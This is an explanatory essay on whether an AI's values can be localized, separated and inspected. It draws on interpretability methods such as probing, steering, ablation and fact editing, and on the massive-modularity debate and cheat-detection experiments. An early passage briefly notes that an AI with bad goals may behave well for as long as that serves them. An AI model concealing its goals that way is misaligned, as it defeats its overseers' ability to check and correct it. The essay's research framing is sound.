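# Modular and domain-general minds, and whether an AI's values can be localized

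## What would it mean for a mind's values to sit in a separate part?

The debate over the modularity of mind is about how much of the mind consists of specialized parts and how much is general-purpose machinery. It took its modern form in 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor made "module" a technical term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes Fodor's modules as unable to use information from elsewhere in the mind while they work. Later writers dropped that requirement, and "module" now often just means a part specialized for one function.

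A similar question arises for artificial intelligence, and it matters most for an AI's values, meaning what the system tends to pursue or avoid across situations. If a value sits in a separate part, developers could read it, check it, and replace it if it is wrong. If it depends on the same parts the system uses to reason and remember, developers may have little evidence of it beyond the system's behavior.

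Behavior is incomplete evidence of a system's goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that never reaches a goal may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with bad goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. They had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. The model may have a standing tendency to collect keys, or it may be applying a rule of thumb from games in which keys open doors, and its moves are consistent with both explanations.

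New situations also make an AI's behavior harder to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Suppose a hospital then uses it on patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Even an observer who knows what the AI maximizes and has a complete record of its past behavior cannot predict which treatment it will choose, because two different internal models of the disease fit the record equally well and favor opposite treatments. In other cases the record does rule out some choices, so behavioral evidence is still useful, though limited.

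John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes what developers would gain in the best case. Suppose a trained AI contains a general search process that accepts a goal as input, and also a concept that matches what its developers want. The developers could then locate both and make the concept the search's goal. This would remove the risk that training leaves the AI with an unintended goal, though Wentworth grants that the developers would still have to choose the right target.

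### Localized, separable and inspectable

People often confuse three properties that a value can have. A value is *localized* if a small, identifiable part of the system carries it. It is *separable* if someone can change or remove it without changing how the rest of the system works. It is *inspectable* if someone can tell what the value is by examining the part or parts that carry it.

A toy case helps to distinguish them. Five rooms stand in a row, with cheese in room 1 and water in room 5. An agent starts in room 2, 3 or 4 and moves one room at a time.

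Agent A has a map, a planner and a table with two entries: cheese 1, water 0. The planner picks the item with the larger number and works out the steps to reach it. From room 4, the water is one step away and the cheese is three, but Agent A goes left toward the cheese because its number is larger. Instead of a map and a table, Agent B stores one instruction for each room: in room 2 go left, in room 3 go left, in room 4 go left.

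The two agents make identical moves from every starting point, but redirecting them to the water takes different amounts of work. In Agent A, an engineer swaps two numbers and the planner works out the new moves. In Agent B, she has to rewrite all three instructions. If she changes only the one for room 3, an agent that starts there steps right into room 4, steps left back into room 3, and moves between the two rooms forever. With 1,000 rooms, Agent A would still need only two changes, while Agent B would need 998.

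Agent B may not even value cheese. If someone swaps the cheese and the water and updates Agent A's map, Agent A turns right, while Agent B walks left to the water. Psychologists use a related test on animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavored drink. Experimenters then let them drink their fill of it and gave them the lever again. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavor, so their pressing depended on the drink's current value to them. A habit, by contrast, persists whatever the outcome is worth. In one common account, described in *Motivational control of habits*, goal-directed control uses a model of the world, as Agent A does, while habitual control retrieves stored scores for actions, which is close to what Agent B does.

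Such tests can distinguish Agent A from Agent B, but an observer cannot determine what an agent values from its behavior without assuming something about how it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for any agent whose rationality is unknown, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Any pattern of behavior can be explained by many combinations of a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the scores into actions. One combination has an "indifferent" planner that produces the same actions whatever the reward, much like Agent B. Another reverses both the reward function and the planner. For example, a twin of Agent A could have a table that scores cheese 0 and water 1, and a planner that seeks the *smaller* number. The twin would make the same moves as Agent A in every possible arrangement of rooms. Preferring simpler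 explanations does not rule out the twin, because it is about as simple as Agent A.

The twin also shows that a value can be localized and separable without being inspectable. Two numbers in the table encode it, and swapping them reverses the agent's course without harming anything else. But someone who read "water 1" in the table would wrongly conclude that the agent was seeking water. She would have to examine the planner too to interpret the table correctly.

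Agent C has the opposite problem. It has Agent A's table and a planner that seeks whichever item has the larger number, but instead of a map it has a set of routes that all lead to cheese. Its value is localized and anyone can read it. When the engineer swaps the numbers, Agent C selects the water, finds no route to it and stays where it is. The value is not separable, because the agent has only learned how to reach cheese.

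Several readers of Wentworth's essay raised a version of Agent C's problem. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone instructed it to hold as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. How separable an AI's values are may therefore depend on how much of its skill would still be useful if its goal changed.

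A small part that contains a value can also have other functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the phrase "strongly localized" for systems whose circuitry is both compact and dedicated to that system alone, because one piece of brain tissue can serve several functions. Removing such a part would remove its other functions along with the value.

A value also doesn't have to be localized for someone to read or change it. A thermometer can detect a fever even though the fever isn't located in any single organ. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that searched mazes for cheese. Eleven separate groups of units tracked where the cheese was, and changing a single number inside the network could alter which goal it pursued. The paper calls the network's goals "redundant, distributed, and retargetable",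 which comes close to separability without localization.

### What a neural network contains

A modern AI system is a neural network, which consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable *weights*, combines the results and passes on a new number. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes a table of values into them. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The network's *activity*, or its activations, is the set of numbers that flow through it as it handles a particular input. Agent A's table corresponds to weights, and its temporary calculation that cheese beats water corresponds to activity.

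The units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer works on the previous one's output. A language model splits text into words and word fragments and keeps a long list of numbers for each, which every layer updates. *Attention heads*, small units that move information between words, do part of this updating. In "Anna sniffed the cheese and threw it away", a head might carry information from "cheese" to "it". Other components, called MLPs, update each word's list separately.

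A single unit seldom stands for a single thing. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore often look for a *direction*, a pattern across many units along which some property varies.

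If two units have activity (4, 2), and the direction for some property is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, then the amount of the property present is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. *Activation steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activity. Adding five times the direction gives (7, 6) and raises the amount to 9. *Ablation* switches something off to see what the network loses. To ablate this direction, a researcher subtracts four times the direction, which gives (1.6, −1.2) and lowers the amount to 0. The part of the activity at right angles to the direction doesn't change. Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head by setting its output to zero.

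Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, a model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests. Either stage can shape what the model tends to pursue or avoid, but training doesn't label the weights that carry those tendencies.

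### Tests for a localized value

A claim that some head or direction carries a value can rest on weak or strong evidence. From weakest to strongest, the usual tests are these:

1. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, can read the value there.
2. Activation steering at that place shifts the value.
3. Ablating the part removes the value more than ablating random parts of the same size does.
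4. The rest of the system's behavior survives the change.
5. The change lasts through later training and holds in new situations.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, carried out most of this sequence for honesty, harmlessness and four other traits. They used probes to select attention heads, compared ablating those heads with ablating equal numbers of random ones, checked the effect on neutral text, and used the selected heads to steer the model.

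To build a probe, researchers record a network's activity on examples that have a property and examples that lack it, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new examples. Success shows that the information is present but not that the network acts on it, as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cautions about its own map of moral concepts. This limitation is especially serious for values, since a model needs some representation of honesty just to follow a story about a liar. A probe that detects honesty in a text may therefore have found the model's representation of the topic rather than a value the model holds.

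Steering goes further than probing because it intervenes in the network. In *BACH-V* (2026), probes for human values worked in all three settings tested, but steering had no significant effect in one of them. A positive steering result also needs a control, because any strong enough push disturbs a network. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses an equally strong push in a random direction, which in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction under study. Even an effect specific to the studied direction can mislead, because the push may activate a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

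Ablation tests whether the network depends on the part, and it too needs a random comparison. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that deleting the direction for one moral concern damaged text about that concern more than text about others, but without a random direction for comparison, the result may reflect the general effect of deleting any stable direction. Ablation can also leave the information in place, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* with networks that track brackets and similar patterns. Jiang deleted the direction that a probe had found, then trained a fresh probe on what remained, and the fresh probe did as well as the old one. A network may store the same fact in two places, so that after one copy is deleted, the first probe fails but a new one can still find the fact. When Jiang instead deleted direction after direction until no simple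 probe could find the information, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy in relative terms, compared with less than 3 percent for random deletions of the same size. An ablation that has little effect may therefore have removed only one copy of a value.

The fourth test bears most directly on separability, and research on editing facts has given it a standard form. Someone who edits a model to place Paris in another country checks that the new answer appears, that it survives rephrasing, and that Marseille stays in France. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that a fact's location in a language model barely predicts where an edit will succeed. They located 652 facts by garbling the subject of a sentence and then restoring the model's activity layer by layer until the right answer came back. The choice of layer alone accounted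 for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8 percent. The result may not hold for every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between location and editing success of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Values may or may not behave like facts in this respect, but finding where a model stores something clearly does not guarantee that this is the best place to change it.

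It is hard to show that a component plays the same role in new situations. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined attention heads that three language models use for simple calculations. In one model, ablating a few heads damaged arithmetic with clock times, a probe could read the task from them, and restoring the leading head's activity repaired 82 percent of the damage. By the usual standards, these results showed that the leading head handled time arithmetic. Quirke then copied its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem to see whether the model would start adding. The scores moved towards the addition answer, but they moved slightly more when the activity came from another subtraction problem. The head seems to have carried general context rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads tested this way passed every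 test, though the experiments covered only some combinations of model and task.

The other hazard is that later training can erase an edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited facts in several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated material, and checked the edits again. Results varied widely across 254 configurations. In one, the share of successful edits fell from 93 to 50 percent, while in another it stayed near 99 percent. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are fragile because they sit in one or a few layers, whereas knowledge from pretraining probably spreads across many and so withstands later changes better. If values follow the same pattern, routine fine-tuning may also be able to erase a value compact enough for developers to swap with a small edit.

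## What does the massive modularity debate claim, and which arguments hold up?

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor divided cognition into two kinds of system. Input systems turn signals from the senses into descriptions of the world, such as that a dog is running this way or that someone has said "wheel". Central systems use those descriptions to form beliefs, solve problems and make plans. Fodor argued that input systems are modules and central systems are not. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, replied with the massive modularity hypothesis, the view that central systems consist of modules too. The dispute matters for values because a value affects behavior largely through planning and deciding, which Fodor assigned to the central systems.

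### Fodor's modules and the central systems

Fodor listed nine marks of a module and counted a system as a module if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. A module works on one subject matter. It starts automatically when the right stimulus appears and usually finishes within half a second. Its outputs are fairly simple ("dog" rather than "proton"), and the person is unaware of the steps that lead to them. It has its own brain circuitry, fails in characteristic ways after damage, and develops on a characteristic schedule.

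The remaining mark, encapsulation, mattered most to Fodor. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates it. Two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after the viewer measures both with a ruler, because the visual system cannot use the measurement. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, quote Fodor's explanation that this is useful because an animal that saw what it hoped or expected to see, rather than what was there, would soon die out.

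Critics dispute even this part of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners who hear "the *eel is on the axle", with a noise over the missing sound, hear "wheel", but they hear "peel" if the last word is "orange". Their understanding of the sentence seems to affect what they hear. Most of the debate, however, concerns the central systems. Fodor's argument about them has five steps:

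1. Central systems decide what to believe.
2. Anything a person knows may bear on any belief, and how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the person's beliefs as a whole.
3. An encapsulated system cannot consult everything the person knows.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot decide what to believe.
5. Modules are encapsulated, so central systems are not modules.

The second step contains two claims, both of which Fodor took from the way scientists test theories. The first is that any fact might bear on whether a belief is true. Suppose a neighbor's curtains are still closed at noon. Whether this suggests she is ill may depend on her work shifts, the weather, last night's football match or the date of a religious festival, and nobody could list the relevant facts in advance. Fodor called reasoning with this property "isotropic". The second claim is that people judge an explanation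 against the rest of what they believe, which he called "Quinean" after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In deciding whether the neighbor overslept or a burglar closed the curtains, people prefer the explanation that is simpler and disturbs fewer of their other beliefs, and they can't judge that by looking at the explanation alone.

Everyday thinking may be less thorough than science, but the argument only requires that it draw on information from many areas. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the argument as hard to resist and identifies only one promising reply, which is to drop the requirement that modules be encapsulated. That reply changes what "module" means and does not refute Fodor's conclusion about modules as he defined them. The argument also applies to AI, because its premises describe what any system needs in order to form beliefs well, whether evolution or training produced it.

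Fodor concluded that the more a mental process draws on everything in the system, "the less anybody understands it", and he called this the First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science. He gave two reasons. First, if every process can use all the information in the system, we would not expect different brain regions to do different jobs, so studying the brain would reveal little about thought. Second, science generally succeeds by isolating simple subsystems that behave much the same alone as they do within the whole, and a system of this kind has none.

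This forecast is pessimistic for anyone hoping to find an AI's values inside a general reasoner, but less so when the goals are simple, because an unencapsulated reasoner can still have localized values. Agent A, the cheese-seeking agent, has a map and a two-entry table. Its planner may use every fact on the map, but its goals still come from the two numbers in the table.

The forecast is more serious for a value such as avoiding harm, because any fact may bear on the belief that an act will harm someone. Developers might find a small part that makes an AI avoid whatever it classifies as harmful, but they would still have to understand the AI's general reasoning to know what it will classify that way. Researchers can record and ablate any unit in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a living brain, but better access does not help them isolate a subsystem that doesn't exist.

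### A weaker kind of module

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby compared the mind to a confederation of hundreds or thousands of small computers, each solving a different problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced. Their candidates include systems for recognizing faces, choosing mates and detecting cheats. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested others for intuitive physics, intuitive biology and tracking one's own worth to other people. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, recalls proposing modules as small as a single concept, which led even Tooby to warn him gently against going too far.

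These cannot all be modules in Fodor's sense, and their defenders do not claim they are. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers asks what kind of module the arguments for massive modularity could support, and concludes that modules need not be encapsulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he ends up requiring only that a module can fail while others keep working and that the rest of the mind cannot observe its inner workings. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module as a mechanism specialized for a function. They add that specialization makes it domain-specific, because a specialized mechanism accepts only inputs of a certain form.

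Carruthers keeps a weaker restriction, which he calls "wide-scope" encapsulation. For example, a module for choosing food that is encapsulated in Fodor's sense could use only taste, smell and its own stored list of foods. If it were encapsulated only in the wide-scope sense, it could look up any memory, as long as it stopped after a few.

A "value module" in an AI would be very different under each definition. If the value sat in a Fodor module, no argument in a prompt could change how the module worked, just as measuring the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't make them look equal. If it sat in a module of Carruthers's kind, developers could remove the module and leave other parts working, but its operation might depend on almost anything the AI knew. In Barrett and Kurzban's sense, having a value module only means that something in the AI is specialized for handling that value, which might not be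 localized, separable or inspectable.

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, points out another ambiguity. Cosmides and Tooby sometimes compare modules to dedicated computers, like a pocket calculator, and sometimes to subroutines in a program. A specialized program doesn't need a specialized machine, since a word processor runs on the same computer as games. A neural network might likewise carry out many specialized procedures on largely the same units, in which case nobody could remove one procedure by cutting out a region.

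### Arguments from design and from animals

Carruthers's argument from design starts from evolution, which builds complex organisms through many small changes. A small change is more likely to survive if it improves one part without damaging the others. Complex organisms should therefore consist of parts that can change independently. The mind is a complex product of evolution, so it probably consists of such parts too. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, traces the reasoning to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that complex systems evolve as hierarchies of nearly independent parts.

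But many biological traits cannot change independently. In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, Woodward and Cowie contrast skin color, which can evolve with little effect on the rest of the body, with the number of lungs. Humans have two lungs because the same genes and developmental processes make the whole body roughly symmetrical, so evolution could hardly change the number of lungs without changing that symmetry. Brain regions may be linked in a similar way. Across species, they grow at different but predictable rates as the whole brain grows, which suggests that selection cannot easily enlarge the region behind one ability without changing the rest.

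Woodward and Cowie also reject the assumption that each function has its own mechanism. Evolution usually adapts what is already there. Feathers first kept animals warm and later helped them fly, and similar genes direct the growth of wings, paws and flippers. In the mind, a mechanism may likewise serve several functions, and some functions may depend on more than one mechanism, as judging depth does. If so, we can't reliably infer the mind's parts from a list of its tasks.

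Even a sound version of the argument would prove less than Carruthers needs, because parts that evolve independently might still handle many subjects or share their inner workings with other parts. *Structural flaws* (2008) separately points out that a modular mind may not be the best design, and that if it were, this alone would not show that it evolved. The argument still supports a modest expectation that the mind has some partly independent components, which may be far smaller than a system for detecting cheats.

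The central premise does not carry over to neural networks. They learn by gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors and then adjusts all the weights together, so learning does not depend on being able to modify one part independently of the rest. Developers do need to do this when they want to correct a single trait in a finished model, but by then training has already shaped its structure.

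The argument from animals also relies on evolutionary history. *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (Wilson 2008) reconstructs it this way. Animal minds are massively modular, and human minds developed from them by small steps, so human minds are probably massively modular too. The evidence that animal minds are massively modular is mostly that animals have specialized learning mechanisms. These mechanisms are domain-specific, but Carruthers does not define modules by domain specificity, so the evidence does not show that animals have modules in his sense.

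Wilson's other objection is that a property can survive any one small change but disappear after many. Suppose a company has 50 departments that never communicate, and each year it opens a channel between two of them. No single channel would integrate the company, but several hundred might. A network that starts from random weights has no ancestors, so the argument does not apply to it. A fine-tuned model develops from a pretrained one, but any modules in the pretrained model would have to survive each round of fine-tuning.

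### Adaptive problems and the library model

Cosmides and Tooby argue from the problems our ancestors had to solve, such as finding food, avoiding predators, choosing mates and dealing with cheats. The best solutions to these problems differ. A mechanism specialized for one problem can be fast and reliable because it does not have to compromise to handle the others, whereas "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". Natural selection should therefore have favored many specialized mechanisms.

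They also argue that a purely general mind could not have survived, for three reasons. First, a learner needs to know what counts as a mistake, and this differs from one domain to another. A general learner that worked out that sex produces children might pursue it at every opportunity, including with close relatives. Second, some useful rules are impossible to learn in one lifetime. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping a relative when the relative's gain in reproductive success, multiplied by their degree of relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors giving up one unit of reproductive success if the sibling gains more than two. A person cannot tell from anything she observes whether she has helped her brother the right amount. Third, a system with no specialized knowledge would have to consider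 too many possibilities to decide anything in time.

Samuels replies with his *library model* of the mind, in which general reasoning machinery draws on a large stock of specialized knowledge, some of it innate. The knowledge does nothing by itself. The same machinery uses whichever part bears on the problem at hand, as one reader might use both a medical handbook and a road atlas.

The library model answers all three reasons. Innate knowledge could include what counts as a mistake in each domain and something like Hamilton's rule, and it could narrow the possibilities the reasoner has to consider. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments work against a general mechanism that has no innate knowledge and treats every problem alike, and Samuels agrees that specialized mechanisms would usually outperform it. But the arguments give no reason to expect specialized mechanisms to outperform a general mechanism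 with rich innate knowledge.

Existing evidence may not distinguish specialized modules from specialized knowledge either. Some people with autism have trouble working out what others believe, despite normal intelligence. Psychologists often infer from this that a specialized module is impaired, but Samuels points out that the same difficulty could come from damage to specialized knowledge that a general reasoner uses.

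Other critics question the starting point. Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that early humans lived through unstable climates and changing social conditions, which would have rewarded flexible learning. Villena doubts that anyone can count the problems. Choosing a mate might be one problem with one module, or it might be many smaller ones, such as judging health and judging loyalty. The argument does give good reason to think that the mind is not a blank slate, but that doesn't establish massive modularity, because a mind with general machinery could also have plenty of innate knowledge.

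Most of the argument fails for a language model. Pretraining measures the model's error in the same way on every subject, by how badly it predicted the next word. The training text can also contain patterns that no individual could observe in a lifetime. The premise that different problems are best solved in different ways may still hold, but it supports specialized knowledge as much as specialized machinery.

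The library model also shows that a general-purpose mind could have localized values. Its values might be stored information that the reasoner uses, as Agent A's planner uses its table. Samuels does not say how the library is arranged, so different brain regions may or may not store different subjects. Even if an AI's values were stored in one place, their effect would depend on the reasoner that used them. A developer who read only the stored values could wrongly assume, as one might with Agent A's twin, that the agent seeks the item with the larger number.

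### The argument from tractability

Carruthers's remaining argument is that the mind, if it is a kind of computer, must make decisions with limited time and memory. A system that checked everything it knew before each decision would never finish, because even 30 beliefs can form more than a billion combinations. Carruthers concludes that each mental process must be encapsulated, at least in the wide-scope sense, and that the mind therefore consists of modules.

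Samuels replies, in a later paper that Villena and the Stanford Encyclopedia both discuss, that a system can have access to all its information without searching all of it. Someone with a library card may borrow any of a million books and still read only two. Good search methods would keep the process manageable without making any information inaccessible. The last step of the argument is also weak, because a general reasoner that stops searching after a while is wide-scope encapsulated, but that does not make it a module.

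Woodward and Cowie go further and use the argument against massive modularity. Deciding whether to cooperate with someone can require knowledge of her character, her past behavior, the stakes and much else. If each module has access to only some of this information, something has to combine it, and that requires working out what is relevant, which is the problem modules were supposed to avoid. They admit that they cannot explain how people do this either.

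This argument's premise carries over to AI systems most easily of the four, because they have limited computing power too. But limited computation doesn't imply encapsulation in AI systems either. In a standard language model, an attention head can compare the current word with every earlier word in the text and give most of them almost no weight. The calculation still finishes quickly despite this wide access.

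### How modules would work together

The main theoretical objection to massive modularity is the problem of coordination, which comes in two forms. Fodor's version, the *input problem*, is about how information gets to the right module. When someone sees one person take another's food without paying, some mechanism has to send that scene to the cheat detector and not to the module for choosing mates. To sort every kind of scene, the mechanism would have to handle all subjects, so at least one part of the mind would be domain-general.

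Clark Barrett answered the sorting problem with an analogy from chemistry. The enzyme lactase breaks down the sugar in milk. The two meet in the gut without anything directing the sugar to the enzyme, and lactase acts only on the molecules that fit it. In the same way, perceptual systems could post their results in a shared space, and each module could respond to whatever matched its template. This is a good answer, and it also removes any need for modules to have narrow access to information, because a module can be exposed to everything and still process very little of it. Language models have a similar shared space, since every layer reads and updates the same list of numbers for each word.

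The *domain integration problem* is harder. People readily combine subjects in one thought, as in "the man who cheated me is hiding behind the blue wall", which involves social exchange, space and color. Some mechanism has to join these elements, and seemingly it must be domain-general. Carruthers proposes that language joins them, since it can put ideas from any module into one sentence. But the mind must do more than combine ideas. Woodward and Cowie argue that a module that takes in the results of all the others, judges which matter, chooses an outcome and works out how to achieve it is simply Fodor's central system under another name.

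Sperber suggests that no such overseer is necessary, because modules could compete for limited mental resources. A man who wakes up and sees a wet street would normally infer that it has rained. But suppose it is the first of the month, when the city always washes the street. If that fact is prominent enough in his mind, the process that uses it gets the resources, and he does not infer rain. Each process is narrow, but the result is sensitive to context. Sperber admits that this is only a vague line of inquiry. It also leaves much of Fodor's question open, because the relevant fact has to become prominent at the right moment, and which fact is relevant may depend on anything the man knows.

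If an AI's values worked as Sperber describes, developers could find every one of them and still not be able to predict what the AI would do. Suppose one module produces honest answers and another produces kind ones. When a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, the answer depends on which module wins the competition, and neither module determines that by itself.

### Are the two sides discussing the same thing?

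Pietraszewski and Wertz think the whole debate rests on a confusion between levels of description. Agent A, for example, can be described at three levels, and all three descriptions can be true at once. At the *intentional* level, it wants cheese. At the *functional* level, a planner picks the item with the larger number. At the *implementational* level, currents flow through a chip.

In their view, Fodor worked at the intentional level, where calling a system encapsulated means that it is cut off from a central agent, the "you" who knows that the lines are equal. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no such agent and every mechanism uses only its own inputs. At that level, massive modularity means only that the mind consists of mechanisms with evolved functions, along with their by-products and some noise, a claim that follows from Darwin's theory. Fodor's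 followers were therefore attacking a claim that evolutionary psychologists were not making.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, accepts that the word "module" has caused confusion but denies that this explains the dispute. Many people on both sides use the word mainly to mean a domain-specific mechanism, including Barrett and Kurzban, although Pietraszewski and Wertz cite them as defining modules by function alone. A mechanism can be domain-specific whether or not there is a central agent, so the two sides often do disagree about the same thing. Natural selection also doesn't guarantee that every mechanism is domain-specific. Whether some evolved mechanisms work across many subjects is a question for experiments, and Pietraszewski and Wertz take a side on it when they call domain-general designs inadequate.

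Egeland has the better case, and Sperber's distinction between a mechanism's inputs and its database, the information it can look up while it works, gives another reason to think so. For example, a word-recognition system takes in sounds and looks them up in a mental dictionary. We can ask how much of the mind's stored information belongs to a mechanism's database without mentioning a central agent, so encapsulation makes sense at the functional level too. Researchers could study the same question in a neural network by changing information outside a given part and checking whether that part's results change.

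Woodward and Cowie identify a more damaging confusion, in which researchers show that something is a module in one sense and then, often, assume that it has the other properties on Fodor's list. But a system can break down on its own without being encapsulated, and neither property shows that it evolved independently. Anyone who finds a specialized part in an AI needs separate evidence that it is encapsulated or separable.

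Searching for modules can still be useful, and Villena recommends keeping massive modularity as a method for generating hypotheses. For example, one group of researchers guessed that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment, and correctly predicted that people would be less angry at someone who harmed them if that person had gained a lot from it. The result supports their account of anger, but not the claim that the whole mind is modular. AI researchers can likewise look for a part of a network specialized for honesty without assuming that the rest of the network is also made up of specialized parts.

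## What do brains and behaviour show about specialized and general machinery?

The theoretical arguments do not establish how much of the mind is specialized, so experiments are needed. Evolutionary psychologists often present their work on a proposed module for detecting cheats as their best evidence that reasoning itself has specialized parts. The evidence on perception and language comes mostly from brain injuries and brain scans.

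### Detecting cheats

The cheat-detection experiments use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each of four cards shows a person's job on one side and their opinion of camping on the other. The visible sides read "biologist", "chemist", "enjoys camping" and "does not enjoy camping". Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that biologists enjoy camping. Only a biologist who dislikes camping would break the rule, so they need to turn over "biologist" and "does not enjoy camping". Most people pick the first of these, but many overlook the second.

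People do much better at the selection task when the rule is about what someone may or must do, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments. Among the four standard patterns of choice, the correct one made up 19 percent of choices for rules about letters and numbers, 29 percent for everyday rules, and 64 percent for rules about what people may or must do. The logic is the same each time, so people cannot be solving the puzzle by logic alone.

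*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) attributed the improvement to a mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. Cosmides gave 24 Harvard students unfamiliar rules, such as an invented tribe's rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a rationed treat that only tattooed men were allowed to eat. In another, tattooed men simply lived in a different place and perhaps ate what was available there. When the rule described an exchange, 75 percent chose correctly, compared with 21 percent when it did not. In a second experiment, which used a private bargain instead of a tribal law, the figures were 71 and 25 percent. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because only 46 percent in the first experiment and 38 percent in the second chose correctly when given a familiar rule about transport.

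Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that any man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Logically, only a tattooed man who eats no cassava breaks this rule, but a cheat is still a man who eats cassava without a tattoo. In two further experiments, 67 and 75 percent of students chose the cards that could expose a cheat, which is the wrong answer in logic, so the exchange stories had evidently not just made them more logical.

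They may still have been using a general ability to reason about permissions. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, tested this with another invented law, under which people had to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle before doing something. In groups of 25 students, 80 percent chose correctly when the law applied to going out at night, 52 percent when it applied to staying home, and 44 percent when it applied to taking out the garbage. All three laws grant permission on a condition, but only the first controls something that students want to do. In a separate group, who read that taking out the garbage was dangerous and that the rock gave protection, 72 percent chose correctly with the garbage law. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a second specialized mechanism, for managing hazards.

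The most damaging objection is that the puzzle may not measure reasoning at all. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) proposes that people pick whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the story. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes a version without any exchange. A prince boasts that in his country anyone of working age has a job, and a journalist must check four citizens. Readers immediately think of the unemployed, and 70 percent choose correctly. When the prince instead remarks that people over 65 have no job, the exception is a working pensioner. That comes to mind less easily, and only 25 percent choose correctly.

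The same authors report that people given a permission rule don't always look for violations. Participants checked whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed a rule requiring cholera immunization for East Africa. When the rule was in force, 62 percent chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When the rule had lapsed and participants were asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15 percent chose those cards, and 71 percent chose the cards that could reveal obedience.

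Defenders of the cheat detector reply that a specialized mechanism should override general comprehension whenever a story involves cheating. That may be true, but to support it, the puzzle would have to produce a result that comprehension could not, and none of these results clearly qualifies. A law against going out without a red rock brings to mind someone sneaking out, while few people would imagine someone sneaking to the garbage. Comprehension could also explain the reversed cassava rule, since a reader who knows that men must have a tattoo to eat cassava will look for men who eat it without one. Sperber, who defends massive modularity, thinks comprehension is itself a module, so he objects to this evidence and not to specialization in general. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that content also affects reasoning in AI systems, which did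 not evolve.

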